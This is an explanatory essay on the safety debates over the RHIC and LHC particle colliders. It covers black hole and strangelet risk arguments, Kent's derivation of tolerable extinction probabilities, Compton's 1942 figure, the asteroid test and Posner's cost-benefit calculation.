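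To assess strangelets, the group could use data that the RHIC panel had lacked. RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and the thermal model that described the debris of gold collisions also described the debris of copper collisions. This supports the panel's disputed use of iron as a substitute for gold. Ellis and colleagues also argued that strangelets were less likely at the LHC than at RHIC, because LHC collisions spread the original protons and neutrons over a larger volume, leaving less material in one place to form a strangelet.

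The count of cosmic rays could not settle whether black holes made at the LHC would be dangerous. As with strangelets, black holes made by cosmic rays would be fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while the LHC's might be slow enough to stay. The group therefore relied on a much longer study by Mangano and the American physicist Steven Giddings. In 2008, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed both that study and the group's own report.

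### If black holes do not decay

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, began by arguing that black holes would decay even if Hawking's derivation were faulty. In quantum mechanics, any decay that the conservation laws allow will eventually happen. A heavy particle can be stable only if it carries some conserved quantity that lighter particles cannot carry away. A black hole made from quarks and gluons carries no such quantity, so it should be able to decay into ordinary particles. They expected this to take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, less time than light takes to cross a proton.

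Giddings and Mangano then supposed that the black holes were instead stable. Most would form from pairs of quarks and would carry an electric charge. A fast charged object loses energy in matter in a well-understood way, whatever it is made of. They calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. Since cosmic rays would have made many such black holes over billions of years, the survival of the Earth and the Sun implies that charged ones are harmless.

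A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be both stable and neutral. It could lose its charge by the Schwinger mechanism, in which a very strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles and the hole absorbs the ones that cancel its charge. But this process closely resembles Hawking radiation, so a theory without Hawking radiation would probably lack the Schwinger mechanism too. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate. They did allow that some unknown fact about horizons might prevent only Hawking radiation, because Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself while the Schwinger mechanism operates outside it.

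### How fast a neutral black hole would grow

Neutral black holes interact with matter only through gravity, so those made by cosmic rays would pass through both the Earth and the Sun. Most of those made at the LHC would also fly off into space. The two colliding quarks rarely have exactly balanced momenta, and even a small imbalance gives the black hole more than the 11 kilometres per second it needs to escape. A few might be slow enough for the Earth to capture. Giddings and Mangano assumed the Earth would capture some and asked how long the planet would last.

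How long a black hole would take to consume the Earth depends mainly on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary weak form. Within that distance, a black hole pulls in matter strongly for its size. Once its reach extends further, only ordinary gravity draws in more matter, and growth slows drastically. If the crossover radius is larger, the hole is already heavier when this slow final stage begins, so the stage is shorter. Under the fastest-growth assumptions, it lasts roughly 600 billion years divided by the crossover radius in ångströms (an ångström is about the size of an atom). At 200 ångströms, that is 3 billion years, and the stage before it can take about as long. The total of about 6 billion years is longer than the roughly 5 billion the solar system has left.

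If the crossover radius is below 200 ångströms, a black hole would therefore grow too slowly to be dangerous. With a larger radius, it might grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, so Giddings and Mangano examined dense stars. The table gives their results by the total number of space and time dimensions, of which people normally notice four.

| Total dimensions | Least time to consume the Earth | Star used as a test | Longest time for that star to last |
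|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (extreme case) | about 300,000 years | white dwarf | a few thousand years |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | white dwarf | about 100 years |
| 7 | 6 to more than 80 billion years | white dwarf | 80 million years |
| 8 to 11 | more than 100 billion years | neutron star | about 10 million years |

The figures for six dimensions assume a Planck scale of 1 TeV, and both increase with the square of that scale. In the slowest cases, a black hole would do no noticeable harm for a very long time. With eight or more dimensions, it would weigh about 100,000 tonnes after 100 billion years and would absorb matter at a rate equivalent to 300 kilowatts.

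### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star like the Sun, with about the Sun's mass packed into a body the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole in most of the cases that matter. A black hole would also grow about 19,000 times faster inside it than inside the Earth. For any crossover radius above 15 ångströms, a black hole would destroy the star within about 5 million years. This range overlaps with the range in which growth on Earth is harmlessly slow, so the two arguments together cover every crossover radius.

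The argument also requires cosmic rays to have made enough black holes. An iron nucleus makes far fewer than a proton of the same energy, because its energy is divided among 56 protons and neutrons. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a suitable white dwarf would capture more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years even if all the most energetic cosmic rays were iron. Strong magnetic fields would spoil the test by draining energy from cosmic rays before they reached the surface, so Giddings and Mangano looked for white dwarfs with weak fields and listed eight that were heavy enough. Judging by how far the stars have cooled, four are about 100 to 150 million years old and four are about 1 to 2.5 billion years old. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, these stars should have disappeared long ago.

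Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs and would stop any of the black holes, but their strong magnetic fields prevent most high-energy cosmic rays from making black holes there. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered the many neutron stars that orbit an ordinary companion star. A cosmic ray that struck the companion could make a neutral black hole, which would pass through the magnetic field undeflected and reach the neutron star. If a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, this would have happened about ten times in a typical old pair, even for the heaviest black holes the LHC could make. Giddings and Mangano treated this as weaker evidence than the white dwarfs because nobody was sure how many of the most energetic cosmic rays were protons.

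### Plaga's challenge

The physicist Rainer Plaga accepted these calculations but disputed the starting assumptions. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that either evaporate at once or never do. Plaga used a published model by Casadio and Harms in which small black holes radiate weakly at first and more powerfully as they grow. In his worked example, a captured black hole reaches a mass of about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation then pushes back the surrounding matter so strongly that the hole absorbs only as much as it emits and stops growing. By then it would be releasing 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, the equivalent of 12 megatons of TNT every second.

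The hole would never consume the Earth, but its heat would ruin the planet. A white dwarf would hardly be affected, because the hole would add only about 1/10,000 of the power the star already loses as it cools. The survival of old white dwarfs would therefore not be evidence against such holes.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied within weeks that Plaga's figure for the radiated power was too large by a factor of about 10²³. A black hole of the size in Plaga's example (10⁻⁵ centimetres) should emit only about a tenth of a microwatt, and the scenario was supposed to involve less radiation than usual. They traced the error to Plaga's use of a formula for ordinary four-dimensional black holes, which would be at least 10¹⁵ times smaller at the same masses. Plaga answered that they had assumed the standard theory, when the point was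 to explore a different one.

The disagreement depends on the mass above which the four-dimensional formula applies. Plaga put it at 190 tonnes, but conceded that the formula was certain to apply only above a much larger mass, about 4 × 10²⁰ kilograms in this example. If the formula takes over only at that larger mass, the hole gives off almost nothing as it grows, and it would consume a white dwarf just as Giddings and Mangano described. The danger Plaga identified therefore depends on using the four-dimensional formula where it probably does not hold, which favours Giddings and Mangano's argument. Casadio, Harms and a third physicist also argued against catastrophic growth in 2009, though Plaga objected that they had limited a key mass in the model to 10 tonnes without giving a reason.

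The reply did not answer Plaga's other objection. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with masses at least three times the Planck scale, because the usual approximations fail for lighter ones. Plaga pointed out that lighter ones might still form, and might interact so weakly that they escape from white dwarfs too. The margin for stopping black holes is not large. In six dimensions, stopping a 14 TeV black hole takes about half of the matter along a solar-mass white dwarf's diameter, although stopping a 7 TeV one takes only a twentieth. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* nonetheless presents Plaga's conclusions as refuted.

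Plaga proposed raising the LHC's energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time, and checking for anything dangerous before going further, rather than abandoning the machine. Plaga also wanted the experiments to watch for long-lived black holes and stop the machine if one appeared, and objected to plans to record and analyse only one event in ten million.

### What the LHC found, and a larger collider

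The LHC's results have made the scenario less plausible. If gravity were strong near 1 TeV, some collisions should produce gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity. These would escape into the extra dimensions, and some energy would appear to be missing. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) reported that the LHC had found no hint of new physics and that searches for missing energy had put the Planck scale above 3.5 TeV, up from a lower limit of about 1 TeV in 2008. By Giddings and Mangano's threshold of three times the Planck scale, a black hole would now need a mass of at least 10.5 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov's threshold of five times gives 17.5 TeV, more than the LHC's entire collision energy. These results do not exclude the lighter black holes in Plaga's second objection.

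The proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the Future Circular Collider, would raise the question again because it could reach a much higher energy, 100 TeV. In 2008 the CERN Scientific Policy Committee warned that the white dwarf argument would need further work for such machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that the argument still excludes charged black holes, which white dwarfs would stop at any relevant energy. Neutral black holes are harder to exclude because heavier ones need more matter to stop them and fewer cosmic rays have enough energy to make them.

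Sokolov and Pshirkov were most worried about the case of six dimensions. They calculated that white dwarfs exclude dangerous neutral black holes in this case only if the Planck scale is below 7.3 TeV. At that value, a white dwarf would have stopped about one black hole in a billion years. By the same arithmetic as for the Moon, a single star would have a 37% chance of having stopped none, so the limit has to be based on several old stars. Neutron stars give a weaker limit, between 4.1 and 5.4 TeV depending on the share of protons in cosmic rays. Above 7.3 TeV, the 100 TeV machine could still make black holes that the survival of stars does not show to be safe. Sokolov and Pshirkov thought that better data on cosmic rays, especially the detection of neutrinos at energies above 100,000 TeV, could close this gap. Even if such black holes were dangerous, the Earth would last for at least hundreds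 of thousands of years, and probably for millions.

### How far the layers are independent

Each layer of Giddings and Mangano's case is needed only if the previous one fails. A disaster requires that the LHC can make black holes, that they do not decay, that they nevertheless lose their charge, and that the argument from the stars is mistaken. The probability of disaster is at most the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. Nobody put a number on any of them. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and the Scientific Policy Committee concluded that the new evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger.

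The second and third conditions are closely linked, which makes a disaster less likely. A shared weakness usually makes layers of protection less reliable, because one fault can defeat them all. But a dangerous black hole requires Hawking radiation to fail and the Schwinger mechanism to work. If the two mechanisms either both work or both fail, any stable black hole would stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is already evidence that charged black holes are harmless.

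The argument from the stars can reasonably count as a separate layer, since it depends on the ages of white dwarfs and on how matter flows towards a heavy object, and very little on what happens at a black hole's horizon. It also holds up fairly well if the estimated growth rate is wrong. If black holes grow faster than Giddings and Mangano calculated, they should do so in both white dwarfs and the Earth, and the comparison between the two depends mostly on the density and speed of sound in each. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker reached the same conclusion by similar reasoning. But the black hole section of CERN's 2008 review took its stellar evidence only from Giddings and Mangano's paper, and Mangano also co-wrote the review, so it was not an independent check on their calculation.

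The stellar argument also matters only if physicists have already been badly wrong about black holes. Someone who is 99.9% confident in the argument today should be less confident after learning that black holes do not evaporate, because the calculation of how white dwarfs stop them still uses parts of the same theory. For example, Plaga points out that the behaviour of the lightest black holes is hard to predict even if the accepted theory is correct. It would be harder still if that theory had failed.

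## Kent's derivation of a tolerable probability of global catastrophe

CERN's reviewers concluded that the LHC posed no danger without saying how much risk they would have accepted. Kent had already tried to work out a tolerable probability of catastrophe for RHIC, in the paper that broke the strangelet scenario into five conditions. He first posted it in September 2000, and *Risk Analysis* published it in 2004. Kent set aside the theoretical case and asked whether the survival of the Moon and stars would have been enough evidence on its own to justify running RHIC.

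### The argument

Kent's reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A risk bound is enough reassurance only if it would be acceptable to go ahead with a true risk equal to the bound.
2. A small probability p of killing N people is at least as bad as the certain death of p × N people.
3. Dar and colleagues' supernova bound for RHIC, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people.
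4. RHIC would never have obtained political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.
5. Therefore, the supernova bound alone did not justify running RHIC.

The same multiplication gives 60,000 expected deaths for the panel's weakest revised lunar bound and 0.12 for its strongest. Kent pointed out that even the strongest bound shows the risk to be negligible only if a one-in-eight chance of killing somebody is negligible.

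### Three thresholds

If one certain death is not negligible, then by the second premise a risk of one expected death is not negligible either. One death divided by a population of 6 billion is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which Kent prints as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The risk of catastrophe over a project's whole life must be well below this figure to count as negligible. With the roughly 8.3 billion people alive now, the figure falls to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the supernova bound allows 166 expected deaths instead of 120.

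Kent took the second threshold from British policy on radioactive waste. In 1992 the National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government, published limits on the risk from disposal sites. As Kent read them, the limits ruled out any event that would kill about five people if its probability was above 10⁻⁶ a year, which is equivalent to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For an event that would kill 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, which Kent rounded to 10⁻¹⁵. With today's population, the probability would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

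The third threshold also counts people who would never be born. Kent supposed that humanity could survive for the Earth's remaining billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years. That makes 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives, or 10 million times the number alive at once. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by 10 million gives 10⁻²² a year.

The strangelet bounds are far above both annual limits. The supernova bound, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 million times the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. The strongest lunar bound is 2,000 times that limit.

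### Treating a bound as the true risk

The first premise is reasonable for someone whose only evidence is the bound, but nobody was in quite that position with RHIC. Anyone who doubted that dangerous strangelets were possible could lower the figure accordingly. To lower the supernova bound to 10⁻¹⁵ a year this way, a physicist would have to believe there was at most a one in 2 million chance that such strangelets are possible. Kent accepted that theory and the bounds might be convincing together, but knew of nobody who had published an argument combining them.

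Kent therefore criticizes the public reassurances that relied on the bounds alone. His argument does not show that RHIC was dangerous or that Brookhaven was wrong to run it.

### A small chance of killing everyone against 120 certain deaths

Most people accept a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of dying without worry, and the bound looks alarming only when multiplied by the world's population. Alvaro De Rújula, who had derived the supernova bound with Dar and Heinz, called that multiplication "absurd" in *New Scientist* in October 2000. Kent replied only by recommending the comment to anyone who automatically trusted scientists' expertise in risk.

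There is something to be said for De Rújula's complaint, because 120 is a ceiling on expected deaths and readers could easily mistake it for a forecast. But the multiplication itself is ordinary practice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at British chemical plants, told its inspectors to use expected deaths as their preferred measure of the danger to a whole population. This advice appears in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH is the set of regulations on major accidents.)

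Kent defended the second premise with two principles. Rational people are normally risk averse, so they consider a gamble at least as bad as its average outcome. And N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death. These imply that the gamble with RHIC was at least 120 times as bad as a single death. But 120 deaths at once might be worse than 120 separate ones, so the argument works only if the average harm per death is at least as high for 6 billion deaths as for 120. This follows from Kent's broader assumption that each further death matters at least as much as the one before.

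Some people would reject that assumption for the sake of fairness. Suppose that one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. It seems fairer to give each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the fairer arrangement has a 25% chance of killing both people and a 25% chance of killing neither. Anyone who prefers it is choosing a gamble over one certain death. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that, in general, a preference for spreading risk equally implies a willingness to gamble with the number of deaths and conflicts with a special aversion to catastrophes. On this view, a tiny chance of killing everyone could be better than the certain death of 120 people.

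But fairness is a weak objection to Kent. If the 120 victims were chosen at random from the whole world, each person would face the same 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk as from the collider, so neither option would be fairer. Most people also seem to be averse to catastrophe rather than inclined to spread the risk. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) found this preference in a majority of individuals when it compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a group of N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them.

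Officials should not necessarily share this aversion, because a policy that gives extra weight to large accidents may save fewer lives overall. HSE moved to using expected deaths after research questioned the use of an explicit penalty for scale. But Kent's premise doesn't need such a penalty. Its wording is "at least as bad", so people who are neutral about risk and count only expected deaths have to accept it too.

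### Would 120 deaths have stopped RHIC?

The fourth premise depends on what people would say is acceptable, and Kent guessed that most would set the limit below about ten certain deaths. Governments approve some measures that they expect to kill more than 120 people, such as higher speed limits. But most of the people whom faster roads put at risk also use them, whereas few of the people whom RHIC might have killed had heard of it. If RHIC had leaked radiation that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, it is hard to imagine anyone approving it.

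This premise also answers part of the objection that Kent ignored the benefits of research. Someone who says that RHIC should not run if it would kill 120 people has already weighed its benefits against those lives. The objection has some force against the two annual limits, and Kent conceded that they might be too strict. Research at RHIC might contribute in some unforeseen way to a discovery that saves a great many people. It might also contribute to a harmful discovery, but anyone who thinks that science has done more good than harm can count the net benefit.

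A 10⁻²² annual chance of losing 10¹⁷ lives is an expected loss of 10⁻⁵ lives a year, which would be offset by a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a discovery that saves one life. If only living people count, the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ allows about the same expected loss. The staff of a large laboratory almost certainly run a greater combined risk driving to work, although that risk is voluntary, unlike the public's risk from RHIC.

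Kent insisted that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible. The laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible, without arguing that it was worth taking.

### What the radiation limit protects

The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ depends on reading the radiation board's figure as a limit on expected deaths. *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2009), published by the board's successor, the Health Protection Agency, describes the 1992 advice. The board recommended that the annual risk to "an average member of the critical group", the people most exposed to a site, should not exceed 10⁻⁵, and it added a design target of 10⁻⁶. Both figures limit the risk to one person, however many people live near the site, and Kent introduced the number of deaths himself.

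Kent also cited a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year on rare natural events that could cause severe radiation injuries, which is closer to a limit on disasters. But the Health Protection Agency's 2008 draft of new advice also applied this figure to the probability that "a person" would receive a high dose. The agency dropped both 10⁻⁶ figures from the final version. It dropped the one for rare events because estimates of their probability were too unreliable for the limit to be effective. This problem would be worse for any numerical limit on extinction risk.

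If the limit applies to individuals, the tolerable probability is much higher. A machine with a 10⁻⁶ annual chance of destroying the Earth would meet the design target, because it exposes each person to a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year. It would also cause 6,000 expected deaths a year given the world population when RHIC opened, or 8,300 given today's. All of the panel's revised bounds would also meet the target, since the weakest (10⁻⁵ over ten years) comes to 10⁻⁶ a year.

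An individual risk limit can't be a sensible standard for extinction. It works for a waste site because only a few people are heavily exposed, and regulators consider the number of people exposed in other ways. The Health Protection Agency wanted planners to keep both the number of people exposed and the dose to each as low as reasonably achievable. In ICRP Publication 77, the International Commission on Radiological Protection explained why regulators should not ignore the total dose to a population because each person's share is small. The commission later advised against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses, and the agency agreed, but that advice doesn't apply to a strangelet disaster, which would kill everyone.

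Kent was therefore right that the number of people affected should matter, but the board had not set a limit of this kind. The rules for chemical plants are a better comparison, because they treat the risk of killing many people at once separately from the risk to each individual. Under Britain's only adopted criterion of this type, an accident that kills 50 or more people is tolerable at most once in 5,000 years. For accidents of other sizes, HSE assumed that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Fifty deaths at a frequency of one in 5,000 a year is 0.01 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by a world population of 6 billion gives a tolerable probability of global catastrophe of 1.7 × 10⁻¹² a year.

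| Basis of the limit | Highest annual risk of killing everyone, 6 billion people | The same, 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation target, read as a limit for each individual | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Chemical accident criterion, extended to the whole world | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Radiation target, read as a limit on expected deaths (Kent) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The same, with 10¹⁷ future lives (Kent) | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² |

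HSE assumed that a risk becomes broadly acceptable at a hundredth of the tolerable level, which here would be about 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Nobody designed this criterion for billions of deaths, so the extrapolation is very rough. Still, the supernova bound for RHIC is more than 1,000 times even this looser figure, and the strongest lunar bound is slightly above it. Kent's complaint about the main bound therefore doesn't depend on the disputed reading of the radiation rules, but the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ does not follow from established policy as directly as he suggests.

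### Counting people not yet born

Kent argued that future lives should be valued as highly as present ones because there seems to be no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and because our lives get their value largely from being part of a continuing human history. Kent also cited the radiation board's principle that people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now. The Health Protection Agency repeated this principle in 2009.

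The principle about waste protects people who will exist from what others leave behind. After an extinction there would be no future people to protect, and whether it is a loss that they never live is a separate question. The principle therefore offers less support than it seems to for counting them, since someone can accept it and still count only the deaths of people now alive. Kent acknowledged that it is hard to say who bears the loss, but thought that it falls both on the people who never exist and on those of us who lose our successors.

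Kent asked whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone but leaving the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so people who think extinction would be far worse must place a high value on future lives. People who do not will find the limit of 10⁻²² unconvincing. Kent did not know which view most people held, and thought policy should follow the majority.

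The multiplier of 10 million also depends on how far ahead the calculation goes. The Health Protection Agency considered numerical estimates of risk unsupportable beyond about a million years. Over a million years, Kent's method gives 10¹⁴ lives and a limit of 10⁻¹⁹ a year. Over 500 years, it gives 50 billion lives and a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, only five times stricter than the limit that ignores future people. However, a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity lasting the full billion years would be enough to justify 10⁻¹⁹, and Kent left out the possibility that people might settle other planets.

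Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, reached a similarly strict standard by a different argument. Tonn began with three obligations to future generations: to treat them fairly, to keep their options open and to let humanity complete its unfinished business. Each led to an acceptable extinction risk of 10⁻²⁰ or less. Both Tonn's and Kent's figures depend on giving great weight to the distant future, so Tonn's is not independent support for Kent's. The same weight also makes prevention look very valuable. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that even a tiny reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe could plausibly have a very high expected value.

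### Could anyone meet the standard?

Kent also considered the objection that limits like these are Utopian and would stop many human activities besides collider experiments. Kent replied "Maybe", but warned against giving up too soon. British policy already used limits of 10⁻⁶ for much smaller disasters, and careful work might reduce the bound for a particular catastrophe by many further orders of magnitude. Kent thought that more theoretical research, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC a great deal. Physicists would have to accept that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen. If a strict policy proved impossible to apply consistently, society should reconsider it, but critics would first need to give specific examples.

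The collider record gives mixed support to this answer. The Brookhaven panel's bound for vacuum decay, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, meets even the limit of 10⁻²² a year, so the standard can be met in principle, but no evidence that strong was available for strangelets. The confidence that any one argument can justify is also limited. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) estimated that more than one scientific argument in a thousand has a serious flaw.

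People also value things other than survival. Many enjoy risky pleasures, and perhaps humanity should not let worry about very small risks spoil its existence. Kent found this arguable, but replied that risk policy counts lives because the value of life is more widely shared and more strongly held than most other values. A policy with a different basis would need its own consensus, and Kent saw no sign of one. The analogy with individuals has another weakness, because a laboratory, unlike a mountaineer, would be accepting the risk on behalf of everyone else.

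### Later use of the argument

The legal scholar Eric Johnson used the expected-deaths test in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), an article on the risks of government research. Johnson calculated that a one-in-10,000 risk of losing the whole human population equates to more than 700,000 certain deaths. Kent's published article had doubled the panel's weakest bounds by mistake, and Kent corrected them in 2015 after Johnson queried them.

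Johnson contrasted RHIC with the way American regulators treat private companies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often take action at a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for RHIC, started the collider after a report whose weakest bound on the probability of catastrophe was one in 10,000. As with the radiation limit, the size of the contrast depends on whether risk is measured per individual or in expected deaths. The bound is 100 times the regulators' threshold by the first measure and 600 billion times by the second.

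No government, regulator or laboratory is known to have adopted Kent's figures, or any other number, as the highest tolerable probability of human extinction. According to Johnson, American law leaves agencies to decide whether the risks of their own research are acceptable. Kent had wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before the next hypothetically dangerous experiment, though he had not expected clear agreement on a figure such as 10⁻²⁰. CERN's 2008 review of the LHC went ahead without an agreed limit.

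## Compton's figure, the asteroid test and cost-benefit analysis as rival yardsticks

When Kent put a number on the tolerable probability of destroying the world, Compton's figure of three in a million had been in print since 1959. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed comparing the risk from the colliders with the risk from asteroids, and in 2004 the American judge Richard Posner weighed RHIC's risk against its benefits in dollars. All three approaches allow more risk than Kent would have called negligible.

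### Three in a million

In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley was designing an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going until it had consumed the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theoretical division, calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

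Compton's figure comes from a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him about the episode. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

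No known calculation produced such a probability. LA-602, the Los Alamos report on the question that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller completed in 1946, compares the rate at which hot nitrogen would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which its electrons would radiate energy away. Air is too transparent to trap the radiation, and the reaction dies out if the losses exceed the gains. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value, and the losses were still greater at every temperature. They also found that only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air.

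The report expresses its safety margin as a ratio of energies, and Kent points out that nobody could derive a probability from it. Doing so would require judging how likely the physics was to be wrong. The physicists also mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work.

Bethe dismissed the risk more firmly over time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to *Time*. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived Compton's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe instead suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton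 probably did give Buck the figure, because he lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and never corrected it.

If so, the calculated risk is worthless, but the limit could still be a sincere statement of what Compton would have accepted. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths in the world of 1945. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out even three in a million, though 7,000 expected deaths might seem tolerable in a war against Nazi Germany. Germany had in any case surrendered before the first test, in July 1945. The figure is therefore a weak precedent, because it comes from Compton's recollection, as reported by Buck, of a limit that he set in secret and that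 fits badly with his own reasons.

Compton's figure has nevertheless become a reference point for AI, partly because Max Tegmark has named a measure of AI risk the "Compton constant". It also tends to be misquoted. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives Compton's odds as one in three million, an error Horgan had already made, and the blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) points out the mistake. Buck reported a limit of three in a million, or about one in 333,000, so the misquoted limit is nine times stricter.

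### The asteroid test

Supporters of the asteroid test would accept a new man-made extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk people already live with. Some versions of the test require it to be far smaller, and some count only natural risks that nobody can avoid.

Kent chose large asteroids because they seem to be the greatest natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. He used a 1994 estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Humanity might survive the impact, so he put the risk of extinction at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. In *The Big One* (2007), a review of Posner's book, the legal scholar Edward Parson gives a similar rate of one such impact every 50 to 100 million years. He expects it to kill most or all people.

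According to Kent, several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for the RHIC bounds. One example is a February 2000 memo to Brookhaven's director, John Marburger. But the test would not have settled the matter. The supernova bound, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, passes if the limit is 10⁻⁸ and fails if it is 10⁻⁹. The lunar bounds range from 10⁻⁶ a year, which fails badly, to 2 × 10⁻¹², which passes easily, so officials would still have had to decide which assumptions about strangelets to trust.

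Kent's main objection is that one risk does not justify another. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not justify those deaths by pointing out that natural causes kill far more. He acknowledged that many thoughtful people find the asteroid test reasonable. A risk far below the natural background barely changes humanity's prospects, and money might save more lives if spent on asteroid defence. That is a reason to work on the larger risk first, but it does not justify adding a smaller one. A hundred projects that each just passed the test would together pose a hundred times the natural risk.

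People can also reduce the asteroid risk. Kent noted that they were already considering countermeasures, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Parson reports that by 2006 astronomers had catalogued 159 of perhaps 200 to 250 asteroids that are at least a kilometre wide and pass close to the Earth's orbit. If they found every large one and showed that none would hit in the next century, the risk for that century would fall well below the long-run average, and a collider that had passed the asteroid test could then fail it.

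A test based on all natural causes of extinction would not depend on asteroids, but the total rate is much harder to estimate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. By the same arithmetic as for the Moon, and ignoring the observation selection effect, this excludes a natural extinction rate above about 10⁻⁵ a year with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, so using that bound as the limit for a collider could allow a risk thousands of times greater than the natural one. The asteroid figure remains the usual choice, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has based a proposed limit for AI on it.

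### Posner's collider calculation

The asteroid test allows the same risk for a trivial experiment as for one that might cure cancer. Cost-benefit analysis lets the limit depend on what people stand to gain. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner applied it to RHIC. As Parson reconstructs the calculation, it has four steps:

1. Extinction would cost $600 trillion. This is 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each.
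2. The probability that RHIC causes it is 10⁻⁷ a year, so the expected loss is $60 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3% a year, that is worth about $500 million today.
3. RHIC's research is worth $250 million a year. After the machine's cost of $1.7 billion, this leaves a surplus of about $400 million.
4. Subtracting the expected loss turns the surplus into a deficit of $100 million, so society would be better off without the collider.

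Posner got the probability by picking a value between the Brookhaven and CERN results, but those were bounds on the risk, so a value between them is not an estimate of it. The physicist Joseph Kapusta made a related objection in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) to another of Posner's figures, an annual risk of less than 1 in 5 million. (Posner attributed it to Dar and colleagues, and it matches their bound for a slow destruction of the Earth.) Kapusta objected that somebody eventually wins a lottery with such odds, whereas RHIC might never destroy the Earth however long it ran, because the laws of nature might not allow it. People can still reasonably assign probabilities to what the laws of nature are, so the calculation isn't meaningless, but the probability should also reflect the theoretical evidence.

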